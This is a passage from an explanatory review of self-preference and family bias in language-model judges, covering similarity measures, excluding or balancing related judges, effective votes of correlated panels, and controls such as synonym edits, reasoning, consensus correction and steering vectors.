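The observed agreement is the probability that both models choose the same option, averaged over all the questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would have if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right 60% of the time on questions with five options, this is

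0.6 × 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.4) / 4 = 0.40

If the models actually agree 55% of the time, their CAPA is (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum. Unlike error consistency, an older measure, CAPA doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice questions and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. Accuracy explains part of the pattern, since a good model is likely to resemble a good judge. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, and significant for every judge.

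A judge can show this effect without recognising the author or finding the wording familiar, because it is likely to accept a mistake it would make itself, however the mistake is worded. But models that make the same mistakes probably also have similar training data and styles, so the correlation can't separate the effect of shared mistakes from the effects of those similarities. For Qwen2.5-72B, the stand-in test suggested that shared mistakes are only part of the cause.

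Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this continues, choosing a judge from another developer will do less to prevent this kind of favouritism.

### Judging choices instead of prose

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge choices instead of prose, to rule out familiar wording as a cause of bias. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters. Each model made 30 selections of the 20 elements most useful for a story. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

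Every model selected from the same ready-made sentences, so no model's writing style could influence the scores. The selections were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made them 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. After adjustment for how good each model's selections were and how harshly each judge scored, the average advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.18 points. This advantage fell to 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost all selections similar scores. Judges varied widely around this average, so some may still have favoured or undervalued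 their own selections.

The models showed no average preference, as both recognition of style and low perplexity would predict. This is mild evidence against shared standards, because we might expect a model that picks 20 elements as the most useful to rate the combination highly. But the models selected elements for usefulness and scored them for other qualities, so they may have applied different standards.

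On the same task, all ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to selections of similar quality labelled as another model's. The difference was about 0.4 points, whether or not the label was true. In the news-summary study, the effect of labels depended on the judge and the collection. Swapping them reduced GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries from 0.73 to 0.32, but its preference for its own CNN summaries only from 0.94 to 0.89. The swap barely changed Llama 2's preferences. Author labels can therefore cause favouritism, but they can't explain self-preference in tests that hide the author.

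### Experiments that would separate the causes

Awuni and colleagues recommend varying how predictable a text is while keeping its quality fixed. One way is to use two open-weight judges and answers that neither wrote. People identify pairs of equally good answers, and the auditor keeps the pairs in which each judge finds a different answer more predictable. If familiarity matters, the judges will tend to make opposite choices. A difference in quality can't explain this because both judges see the same pair, and self-recognition can't because neither judge wrote the answers.

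Different tastes could still explain the preference. A stricter test would have an unrelated model reword one answer in several ways. The auditor would keep versions that people consider equally good and that match in content, length and layout but differ in perplexity for the judge. If the judge prefers the more predictable versions, familiarity is a likely cause.

To separate familiarity from recognition, researchers need answers that the judge wrote but finds hard to predict, and answers from other models that it finds easy to predict. The judge can produce the first kind by sampling less probable tokens. It then chooses between each of these answers and an equally good answer of average predictability from an unrelated model. The invented figures below show how often the judge would pick each kind of answer under each explanation.

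| Answer | Recognition | Familiarity | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own, easy to predict | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| Judge's own, hard to predict | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| Another model's, easy to predict | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Another model's, hard to predict | 50% | 35% | 50% |

Ordinary tests mostly compare the first row with the last, where recognition and familiarity both predict that the judge will prefer its own answer. Their predictions differ in the two middle rows. The auditor should also ask the judge, in a separate conversation, which answers it wrote. If it doesn't recognise its own hard-to-predict answers, recognition would predict 50% for them instead of 65%. The two predictions for the second row would then differ by only 15 points instead of 30.

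Researchers who can change a model's activations can test this more directly. They could add the self-recognition vector to one of two equally good answers while the judge decides which is *better*, then move it to the other answer and see whether the judge's preference switches too. A random vector of the same size would show whether any disturbance has this effect. A vector for cheerful tone would also be a useful control, since cheerful texts activate the self-recognition vector.

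To test whether shared mistakes explain the bias, the auditor can compare the judge's verdicts on three wrong answers: its own, an unrelated model's with the same mistake, and an unrelated model's with a different mistake. If the judge accepts the same mistake equally often from either author, authorship and wording make no difference. If it accepts its own version more often, shared mistakes can't be the whole cause. This test needs only the judge's verdicts, so it also works with commercial models that don't reveal their activations or the probabilities they assign to other models' text.

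## Choosing and combining judges

Evaluation organisers can limit favouritism, even without knowing its cause, by choosing judges carefully. They can stop a judge from scoring its own or its relatives' answers, use a judge unrelated to every candidate, or combine judges from different families. They still need some human ratings in each case, because models can share errors that no other model will catch.

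### Excluding related judges

If no judge assesses a candidate from its own family, self-preference and family preference can't affect the scores. But the excluded judge may be the best one available. When Pombal and colleagues had models predict whether programs would pass their tests, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, at 97%, and also had the highest self-preference. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would lower accuracy only slightly, to 95%. But if Claude models were candidates too, and the organisers wanted one judge for every candidate, the best remaining judges would be right only 79% of the time.

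A less accurate judge can produce a fairer ranking than a more accurate one that shows favouritism, because random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts and favouritism doesn't. This fails if the weaker judge's mistakes are also systematic, for example because it passes any program that looks sophisticated.

Excluding related judges can also leave candidates with different judges. Suppose three developers each supply a judge and a candidate, and the candidates are equally good. Judge A gives everyone 8 out of 10, judge B gives 7 and judge C gives 6. Without its own judge, candidate A averages 6.5 and candidate C averages 7.5, only because some judges are more lenient than others. Pairwise comparisons avoid this if the same judges assess both candidates in a pair and are unrelated to either. With one judge from each of five families, three would remain for a pair from two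 of those families.

The same rule applies to a panel that supplies the reference verdict. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models as the reference. GPT-oss-120B was one of the five, and measured against that vote it showed no self-preference (a ratio of 1.00). When they rebuilt the reference without it, its ratio rose to at least 1.26, so including its own vote had made its bias look smaller than it was.

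Exclusion works only if organisers know which models are related, and company names are an unreliable guide. A judge may have written or rated a candidate's training data, which can cause preference leakage. For example, Koyama and colleagues link LLaVA-1.5's preference for its two successors to shared resources. LLaVA-NeXT reused a component of LLaVA-1.5 and some of its training data, and LLaVA-OneVision learned from image descriptions that a LLaVA-NeXT model had written. The developers published this history. If a developer hasn't published such details, organisers should ask which models wrote or rated its training data, and treat a missing answer as a possible link.

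### Balancing a panel by family

If there are too few good unrelated judges, a panel can include one relative of each candidate so that their preferences offset each other. The preferences cancel completely only if they are equally strong. Suppose A's relative adds 8 percentage points to A's chance of winning, B's relative adds 3 to B's, and two other judges are neutral. The average of the four still favours A by (8 − 3) / 4 = 1.25 points. Replacing B's relative with a neutral judge would raise this to 8 / 4 = 2 points, and removing both relatives would reduce it to zero. Excluding relatives is therefore better than balancing them, provided the remaining judges are good enough.

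Awuni and colleagues compared other panels with a balanced one, which had one judge from each of their four model families. When one judge shared a family with one candidate, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from the balanced panel's (95% interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Family preference may not explain all of these differences, because any change of judges alters some verdicts. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family. Using only the Qwen judge changed 22.1%, and using only the Gemma judge changed 58.3%, though the Gemma judge's verdicts mostly depended on the order in which the answers appeared.

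The researchers compared their average family lift of 6.7 points with the gaps between neighbouring entries in an AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten from May 2026. The lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps. They caution that this is "only a scale comparison", since the lift and AlpacaEval's win rate are different quantities, and they don't claim that their panel would reorder the leaderboard.

They recommend that no candidate's family dominate the panel, and that organisers report how results change with its composition. One way to check this is to recalculate the ranking, leaving out one judge family at a time. If two models swap places when one model's relatives are removed, the evaluation hasn't established which is better.

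### What mixed panels have achieved

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularised panels of small models from different families, after an earlier proposal had combined several large judges. Its panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4 Turbo. The judges decided by majority vote whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table shows the judges' agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa.

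| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4 on two of the three sets, but it was hardly better than its own best member. GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt, since telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

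The panel scored models more evenly. Verga and colleagues measured how far each judge's accuracy score for a model differed from the human score. These differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the most uneven judge. But all three panel members had relatives among the candidates, so the panel reduced favouritism without excluding it. The researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Command models. Cohere also employed the annotators, but they didn't know which model had written each answer.

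Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges from five families. The next table shows how many times more often each judge marked failed tests as passed for its own programs than for unrelated models' programs. It also shows the same ratio for the panel.

| Whose programs | Ratio when the model judged alone | Ratio for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
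| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

GPT-5's ratio falls a lot with the panel, but it is still high at 4.18. This is more likely to be because GPT-5's mistakes are hard for any judge to find than because of favouritism, since GPT-5 has only one of the panel's five votes. The panel's ratios are highest for GPT-5, Claude and Qwen, which were among the study's four best models at programming, and well below 1 for Llama and Gemma. On IFEval, whose instructions can be checked mechanically, most ratios also fell, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

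A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues separately analysed the tests that every candidate had failed. This gave 1,850 cases, each a single program checked against a single test. The right verdict was always "failed", so the judges could agree beyond chance only by wrongly passing the same cases. They did so to some extent, with agreement of 0.154 on a scale similar to kappa.

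They also conclude that panels reduce bias mainly by including accurate judges, but their regression doesn't support this. It predicts the average self-preference of a panel's members when they judge alone, not the self-preference of their combined vote. Its coefficient for accuracy is positive, so this average was higher in panels with more accurate members.

Koyama and colleagues built Pomms, a weighted panel for judging image captions, and fitted its weights to human ratings. They added models one at a time, and the results show that a bigger panel isn't always less biased. The table gives self-preference in standard deviations. The other columns show how closely the rankings matched human ones, with 100 for a perfect match.

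| Evaluator | Self-preference | Nebula captions | Flickr8k captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 | 1.31 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| The same plus Eagle2 | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| The same plus LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |

InternVL2.5 had the strongest self-preference of all the models, which may explain why adding it to GPT-4o increased the bias. The five-model panel had the lowest bias of these four, but it agreed less with people on Flickr8k than GPT-4o did alone. The three-model panel is arguably the better compromise. Because the bias scores are relative to the other judges, averaging several judges lowers them whether or not the models share a preference.

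### Why nine judges may be worth two

Combining judges improves accuracy only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If nine judges are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2%. If they are all wrong on the same questions, the majority is wrong on 20%, no better than a single judge.

Most panels fall between these extremes. Suppose each of *n* judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then

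σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The average of *m* independent judges would have a variance of σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.45 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.45) = 9 / 4.6, or about 2.0, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise this number above 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2.

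Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and a judge made an error if it disagreed with their most common label. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 across the 36 pairs, which gives 2.18 effective votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the average correlation was 0.440, which gives 1.99.

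Two later studies used larger panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a lower correlation among ten open-weight judges, while *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth no more than Kohli's nine.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main task | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| Kohli, main task with written reasoning | 9 | 0.456 | 1.94 |
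| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.440 | 1.99 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.206 | 3.51 |
| Li and colleagues, three tasks | 32 | 0.43–0.49 (implied by the votes) | 1.97–2.23 |

Anyone who treats correlated votes as independent will be overconfident. At a correlation of 0.206, the true variance of ten judges' average vote is 2.85 times what it would be if they were independent, so a confidence interval should be about 1.7 times as wide. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same label on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

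Nine votes is too high a standard, though, because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and found they were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes. These labels had nothing in common except the item, so the whole shortfall came from some items being more contentious than others. The same formula gives roughly 3.9 to 5.5 votes for nine people, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same three tasks.

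The estimated value of a panel also depends on what counts as an error. Li and colleagues compared the spread of labels from their 32 judges with the spread of human opinion. By that measure, the panel was as good as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, and they estimate that using an unlimited number of similar judges would raise this only to 2.4 to 4.0 people.

Choosing judges from different families helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's main task, the correlation between judges' errors was only 0.047 higher within families than between them. The two judges with the most correlated errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 independent votes, compared with 2.09 for seven judges with the panel's average correlation. In one of the datasets in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*,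 the correlation was 0.19 higher within families than between them, but ten judges were still worth only 3.36 independent votes.

More complex ways of combining the votes don't solve the problem either. On the main task, the majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy only to 72.2%. Across four datasets, the most reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and independent judges.

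A panel with few effective votes can still reduce favouritism. The number of effective votes reflects errors that vary from item to item, while favouritism shifts scores consistently in one direction. If one judge in nine adds 9 points to a relative's score and the others are neutral, favouritism raises the average by 1 point, whether the panel has two effective votes or nine. But if all nine judges add 9 points to the same candidate's score, the average rises by the full 9 points.

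### Selecting members and keeping a human-rated sample

A small panel of judges is usually enough. In Kohli's study, five judges were worth 1.96 independent votes on average, 90% of what all nine provided. The most accurate judges don't necessarily make the best panel, because they may make the same errors. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the majority vote's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

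Li and colleagues tested this more systematically. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. This made the panel's errors 25% to 56% more diverse, by their measure, and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The accuracy gains are small, and a search through many possible panels will find some that do well by chance, so organisers should check the chosen panel on new items.

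Selecting judges this way requires human ratings, and so does deciding whether to use a panel. On two of Kohli's three language tasks, the best single judge beat the panel, by 6.5 points on one and 2.5 on the other. But Kohli could identify that judge only because the correct labels were available.

The human-rated sample should include both split and unanimous verdicts. About 90% of the panel's errors on Kohli's main task were on items where the judges disagreed, so human ratings correct the most errors there. But the judges disagreed on 68% of items, too many for people to rate in a large evaluation. And if people rated only those items, they would miss the errors that all the judges made together.

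Kohli's estimates of effective votes stabilised after about 200 items, so that is a reasonable sample size to start with. If a panel agrees with people on 80% of 200 items, the margin of error is about 5.5 points. That is precise enough to identify a poor judge but not to detect a family preference of a few points. To look for such a preference, organisers should add more pairs in which a judge's relative faces an unrelated model, and have people rate them without seeing the models' names or the panel's verdicts.

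## Changing the texts, the instructions or the scores

Organisers who can't replace a biased judge can try to make it fairer by editing the texts it reads, changing its instructions or correcting its scores afterwards. With an open-weight model, they can also alter its activations while it judges. Researchers have tested these methods on different models and with different measures of bias, so a 30% reduction in one study may be worth less than a 10% reduction in another.

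A control can also reduce the measured bias by making the judge worse. Suppose a judge's own answer is the better one in 60% of comparisons. The judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 when that answer is better and 0.5 when it is worse. By the earlier formula, its bias is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14. A control then lowers the two probabilities to 0.7 and 0.4. The bias becomes 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.02, so the favouritism seems to have gone, but the average probability the judge gives to the better answer has fallen from 0.74 to 0.66. Studies should therefore report accuracy alongside any reduction in bias, and not all of them do.

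### Replacing a few words

If a judge favours its own text because it recognises the style, disguising the style should reduce the bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested this by editing the candidate answers before the judge compared them. Replacing a few words with synonyms made judges less able to recognise their own answers and less likely to prefer them. The method needs no access to the judge's activations, so it also works with commercial models.

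The next table, from the preprint of the same work, *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), shows how often three judges picked the correct answer when the wrong answer was their own. The questions came from QuALITY, a test set of multiple-choice questions about long passages.

| Judge | Original answers | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
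| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |

Accuracy rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, but the judges were still wrong about two thirds of the time. Some of the gain could come from noise, because all three judges started well below 50% and more random verdicts would have raised their accuracy. Replacing 29% of Mistral's verdicts with coin tosses would have produced the same improvement, and for the other two judges about 15% would have been enough.

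Mahbub and Feng suggest a way to tell whether an edit acts mainly on self-preference. They compare how far the edit shifts a judge's preferences when one of the two answers is the judge's own with how far it shifts them when other models wrote both. An edit that shifted preferences by 8 points in the first case and 2 in the second would be acting mainly on self-preference, whereas a shift of 8 points in both would mean the edit disturbs the judge's verdicts in general.

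Comparing a judge's own wrong answers with stand-ins, which are wrong answers from other models, would provide a stricter check. Roytburg and colleagues did this on QuALITY with three other judges. Llama-4-Scout picked its own wrong answers 6.5 percentage points more often than the stand-ins. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B picked their own wrong answers 30.0% and 33.5% of the time, but this was 6.5 and 7.6 points less often than they picked the stand-ins. Disguising the answers can't remove favouritism that these two judges didn't show, even if it changes how often they pick their own wrong answers. To measure how a disguise affects favouritism, an auditor should make the same kind of edits to the stand-ins and see whether the judge's preference for its own answers shrinks.

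### Why a fuller disguise can fail

Replacing two words reduces self-preference a little, but when Mahbub and Feng went further towards removing all the differences in style, self-preference recovered. They conclude that recognition and preference can operate on many levels of meaning, not just on word choice.

The result shows that surface style isn't the only cause of self-preference, but it doesn't show that the judge recognises its own ideas. If the two candidates have the same style, they differ mainly in their conclusions, and the judge may favour its own conclusion because it repeats the mistake it made when writing it.

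An auditor could separate these explanations by neutralising the style of every answer and then repeating the earlier test for shared mistakes. If the judge still favours its own answer over another model's answer that makes the same mistake, it may be responding to how the argument is built.

Heavy rewriting also risks changing the quality of the answers. A model that rewrites a text may correct a mistake, drop a qualification or make a weak argument clearer. Even replacing a word with a synonym can break computer code, invalidate a mathematical proof or make a quotation inaccurate, and in a translation the choice of words is part of what the judge assesses. Light editing is therefore safer, and it suits ordinary prose best. Organisers should edit both answers with a model unrelated to the judge, and have people check a sample for changes in meaning. Hiding developers' names is a separate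 edit that counters only favouritism towards a name.

### Splitting the verdict into dimensions

A judge's favourable impression of an answer may determine the rest of its assessment. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the judge compare two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing a winner. The idea comes from research on human decisions, where breaking a complex judgement into simpler ones can reduce reliance on intuition. The researchers call the comparison with people a functional analogy and don't claim that models have human memory limits.

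On their equal-quality pairs, they report an average reduction of 31.5% across four judges.

| Judge | Bias before (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 30.7 | 69.9% lower, or about 9.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.6 | Lower |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.1 | Lower |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15.2 | Lower |

LongCat accounts for much of the 31.5% average reduction in bias. The other three judges improved by only about 19% on average if that figure is the mean of the four judges' reductions, or by about 10% if it is the fall in their mean bias. LongCat's remaining bias is still above the 8 points that Yang and colleagues treat as small.

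This experiment didn't include four other models with a bias above 8 points, among them Grok-3-Mini and both versions of Qwen3-235B. It also didn't include judges that undervalue their own answers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the method works by making judges choose their own answers less often, it could make Claude's bias against its own answers worse.

It is also unclear which method produced the reduction. The paper describes a majority vote over the five dimensions, but the printed prompt asks the judge to consider the dimensions, decide on "overall quality" and reply with a single letter. If the researchers used this prompt, the judge never wrote down five choices that could be counted. An organiser who wants a real majority vote should ask for a letter for each dimension and count them in software, though this would be a different control and would need its own test.

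Yang and colleagues say that the judges remained about as good at recognising a clearly better answer, but give no figures. Their competence check uses only pairs with large differences in quality, so it could miss a decline in a judge's ability to choose between closely matched answers, which decide most rankings. A majority vote also gives clarity the same weight as accuracy, so an answer with a serious factual error could win by doing better on the other four dimensions.

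### Reasoning before the verdict

Another simple change to the instructions is to ask a judge to explain its reasoning before it decides. Wei-Lin Chen's group compared verdicts given alone, after step-by-step reasoning, and after much longer reasoning. On mathematics and factual questions, judges picked their own wrong answers less often after step-by-step reasoning, and least often after long reasoning. The relative reduction was larger for mathematics and programming than for factual questions.

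The long-reasoning judges were different models, which their developer had trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. Their better results could come from that training as well as from longer reasoning. The comparison between giving only a verdict and reasoning step by step is easier to interpret, because the same models did both.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated that comparison with five judges and added stand-in answers. The next table shows the surplus in percentage points, first without reasoning and then with it.

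| Judge | Mathematics (MATH500) | Factual questions (MMLU) | Programming (MBPP+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

The researchers call the results inconsistent and note increases for Qwen models. The clearest increases were in mathematics, where the surplus doubled for Qwen2.5-7B and rose from below zero to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B. Averaged over the five judges, the surplus rose from 2.1 to 8.5 points in mathematics but fell from 12.8 to 2.7 on factual questions and from 4.8 to 2.1 in programming, so reasoning did not increase it in every subject.

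The mathematics figures without reasoning are also uncertain because they come from only 29 wrong answers for Qwen2.5-7B and 28 for Qwen2.5-14B, whereas the figures with reasoning come from 148 and 122. We can be fairly confident that these two judges favour their own wrong answers when they reason, but less confident that reasoning causes this.

On factual questions, reasoning slightly raised the average probability that Llama-3.3-70B gave to its own wrong answers, from 65.4% to 68.2%. The surplus still fell because the probability it gave to the stand-ins, which were other models' wrong answers, rose more, from 42.1% to 58.5%. All five judges gave the stand-ins more support on MMLU after reasoning.

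A likely explanation is that a judge asked to reason solves the question again, repeats its mistake and rejects the correct answer, regardless of who wrote the other answer. It then shows less favouritism but makes more mistakes on these questions, all of which it had already got wrong. Reasoning may still improve its verdicts on the questions it can answer correctly, so an organiser has to measure accuracy on both groups.

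The two studies disagree even without the stand-ins. On MMLU, Wei-Lin Chen's group found that reasoning reduced how often judges picked their own wrong answers, while Roytburg and colleagues found an increase for four of the five. Different counting methods may contribute to the disagreement. Chen's group records a tie when a judge's choice changes after the order of the answers is swapped, so reasoning could lower the group's figure by making verdicts less consistent.

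Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes slightly raised self-preference on equal-quality pairs. Explaining a verdict therefore doesn't necessarily make a judge fairer, and a persuasive explanation isn't evidence that authorship played no part. Written reasoning is still useful for finding errors.

### Pulling judges towards their consensus

Scores can also be corrected after judging. In *UDA* (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment), Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, without human ratings, to bring different judges' ratings closer together.

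The method starts with Elo ratings. After each comparison, ordinary Elo changes a candidate's rating by

*K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the chance of winning that the current ratings imply, and *K* sets how much a single comparison matters. UDA adjusts both *K* and the result:

1. The judge writes its own answer to the request that the two candidates answered.
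2. A language model converts all three answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning and style.
3. Software measures how similar the candidates are to each other and to the judge's own answer.
4. The neural network uses these measurements to choose a value of *K* and a result between 0 and 1 for each candidate.
5. The Elo formula updates the ratings with these values.
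6. During training, the network learns to bring each judge's ratings closer to the consensus, which is the average of all the judges' ordinary Elo ratings.

Suppose two candidates have equal ratings, so the expected result is 0.5, and the judge picks the one whose answer closely resembles its own. With the usual *K* of 32, the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. If the network discounts the win because of the resemblance, it might lower *K* to 20 and the result from 1 to 0.6, and the winner would gain only 20 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 2 points.

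The researchers trained the network on 500 requests, with ten models as both candidates and judges. They tested it on 100 new requests for which people had also rated the answers. The correction reduced the average standard deviation of the ten judges' ratings of the same model by 63.4%, from 194 points to 71. Before the correction, the judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above.

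Accuracy seemed to improve too. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But each correlation covers only ten models, so for a single judge, a correlation of 0.81 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.95.

Averaging the judges' ordinary ratings did better than UDA, with a correlation of 0.89, so an organiser who already has verdicts from all ten judges has little reason to use UDA. It could be more useful to someone who trains it once with many judges and later wants to run only one of them, because it would save most of the cost of a panel.

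As printed, the network's inputs describe the texts but not the judge's verdict, and the network's result replaces that verdict in the Elo formula. Taken literally, this means the ratings would depend on what the judge writes and not on which answer it picks. The published code may include the verdict in some other way, for example through the order of the two answers, so an organiser should check this before relying on the method.

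Independent human ratings would also help. Zhipu AI's annotation team supplied the human labels, several of the researchers worked at the company, and three of the ten models were its own GLM models. Those three models also supplied three of the ten votes in the consensus that every judge learned to match, so a shared preference for GLM answers would have affected it.

### When the consensus is wrong

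UDA assumes that judges' biases tend to cancel out when combined. The correlation of 0.89 suggests that this assumption held fairly well for these ten models, but it fails if most judges are biased in the same direction.

Suppose five judges rate the same model, and each judge's rating moves halfway towards the average. The invented errors below show how far each rating is above or below the model's true strength.

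| Situation | Errors before | Average error | Errors after | Total size of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite biases | +80, +80, −80, −80, 0 | 0 | +40, +40, −40, −40, 0 | 320 → 160 |
| Shared bias | +80, +80, +80, +80, 0 | +64 | +72, +72, +72, +72, +32 | 320 → 320 |

In both cases, the spread of the ratings halved, so the judges agreed more. When their biases were opposite, the judges also became more accurate. When four judges shared a bias, the total error stayed the same and the one accurate judge became inaccurate. A researcher who measured only disagreement would consider both cases equally successful.

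Zhang and colleagues prove a simplified result consistent with this example. If every judge moves part of the way towards the average, the total size of the errors can't increase, and it stays the same if all the errors point in the same direction. The researchers acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

Their own experiment shows that judges can agree more while their ratings get worse. When they removed the measurements that involved the judge's own answer, the judges agreed even more closely, with an average standard deviation of 66 points, but the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below the 0.65 without any correction.

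This is a practical problem because even panels of judges from different companies make many of the same errors. Before using a consensus as a target, organisers should compare it with human ratings and look for patterns in the differences. If the consensus overrates long answers, for instance, training judges to follow it will spread that preference to judges that didn't have it.

### Steering the judge's activations

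With an open-weight model, researchers can try to reduce self-preference without changing the text, the instructions or the scores. *Breaking the Mirror* tested this with steering vectors, which work like the vector for self-recognition.

The researchers built the vectors in two ways. In contrastive activation addition, the vector was the average difference between the judge's activations for biased and unbiased verdicts, recorded at the last ten tokens. The second method repeatedly adjusted a vector to make the unbiased verdict more likely and the biased one less likely.

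On XSUM news summaries, the researchers added either a contrastive vector, multiplied by 0.5, or an optimised vector, multiplied by 0.1, at the model's 14th layer. They chose these multipliers because a vector has no effect if it is too weak and can disrupt the model if it is too strong. Steering moved a judge that preferred its own summaries towards the average preference of an unbiased judge, both in blind tests and when it had information about authorship.

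That result concerns the average, which can look right even when individual verdicts are wrong. The main side effect to test for is whether the vector makes a judge reject its own summary even when that summary is better, as in the invented example where the bias disappeared and accuracy fell. The vector could also change verdicts on pairs of summaries by two other models, where self-preference plays no part.

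The training examples create a second problem. Roytburg and colleagues later warned that a control may correct the wrong thing if it targets verdicts that haven't been compared with a stand-in. If a judge picked its own worse summary because it was guessing, the vector may represent uncertainty instead of self-preference. It would be safer to build the vector only from cases where the judge favours its own worse answer and rejects an equally bad stand-in.

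Steering is still better suited to research than to routine evaluation, because it doesn't work through an ordinary commercial API and users have to choose the vector, layer and strength again for every model.

### Choosing a control and checking it

The table lists the main controls. Several address different causes, so an organiser can combine them but has to test the combination as a new control.

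| Control | Reported effect | Known failure or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a few words with synonyms | Judges picked the correct answer 3 to 7 points more often when their own was wrong | Small gain, which could partly be noise |
| Remove most differences in style | Self-preference returned | Judges can still respond to the content |
| Compare separate dimensions | Bias 31.5% lower on average for four judges | Most of the gain came from LongCat; no exact accuracy figures |
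| Reason before the verdict | Surplus fell in 11 of 15 tests | It rose for three of five judges in mathematics |
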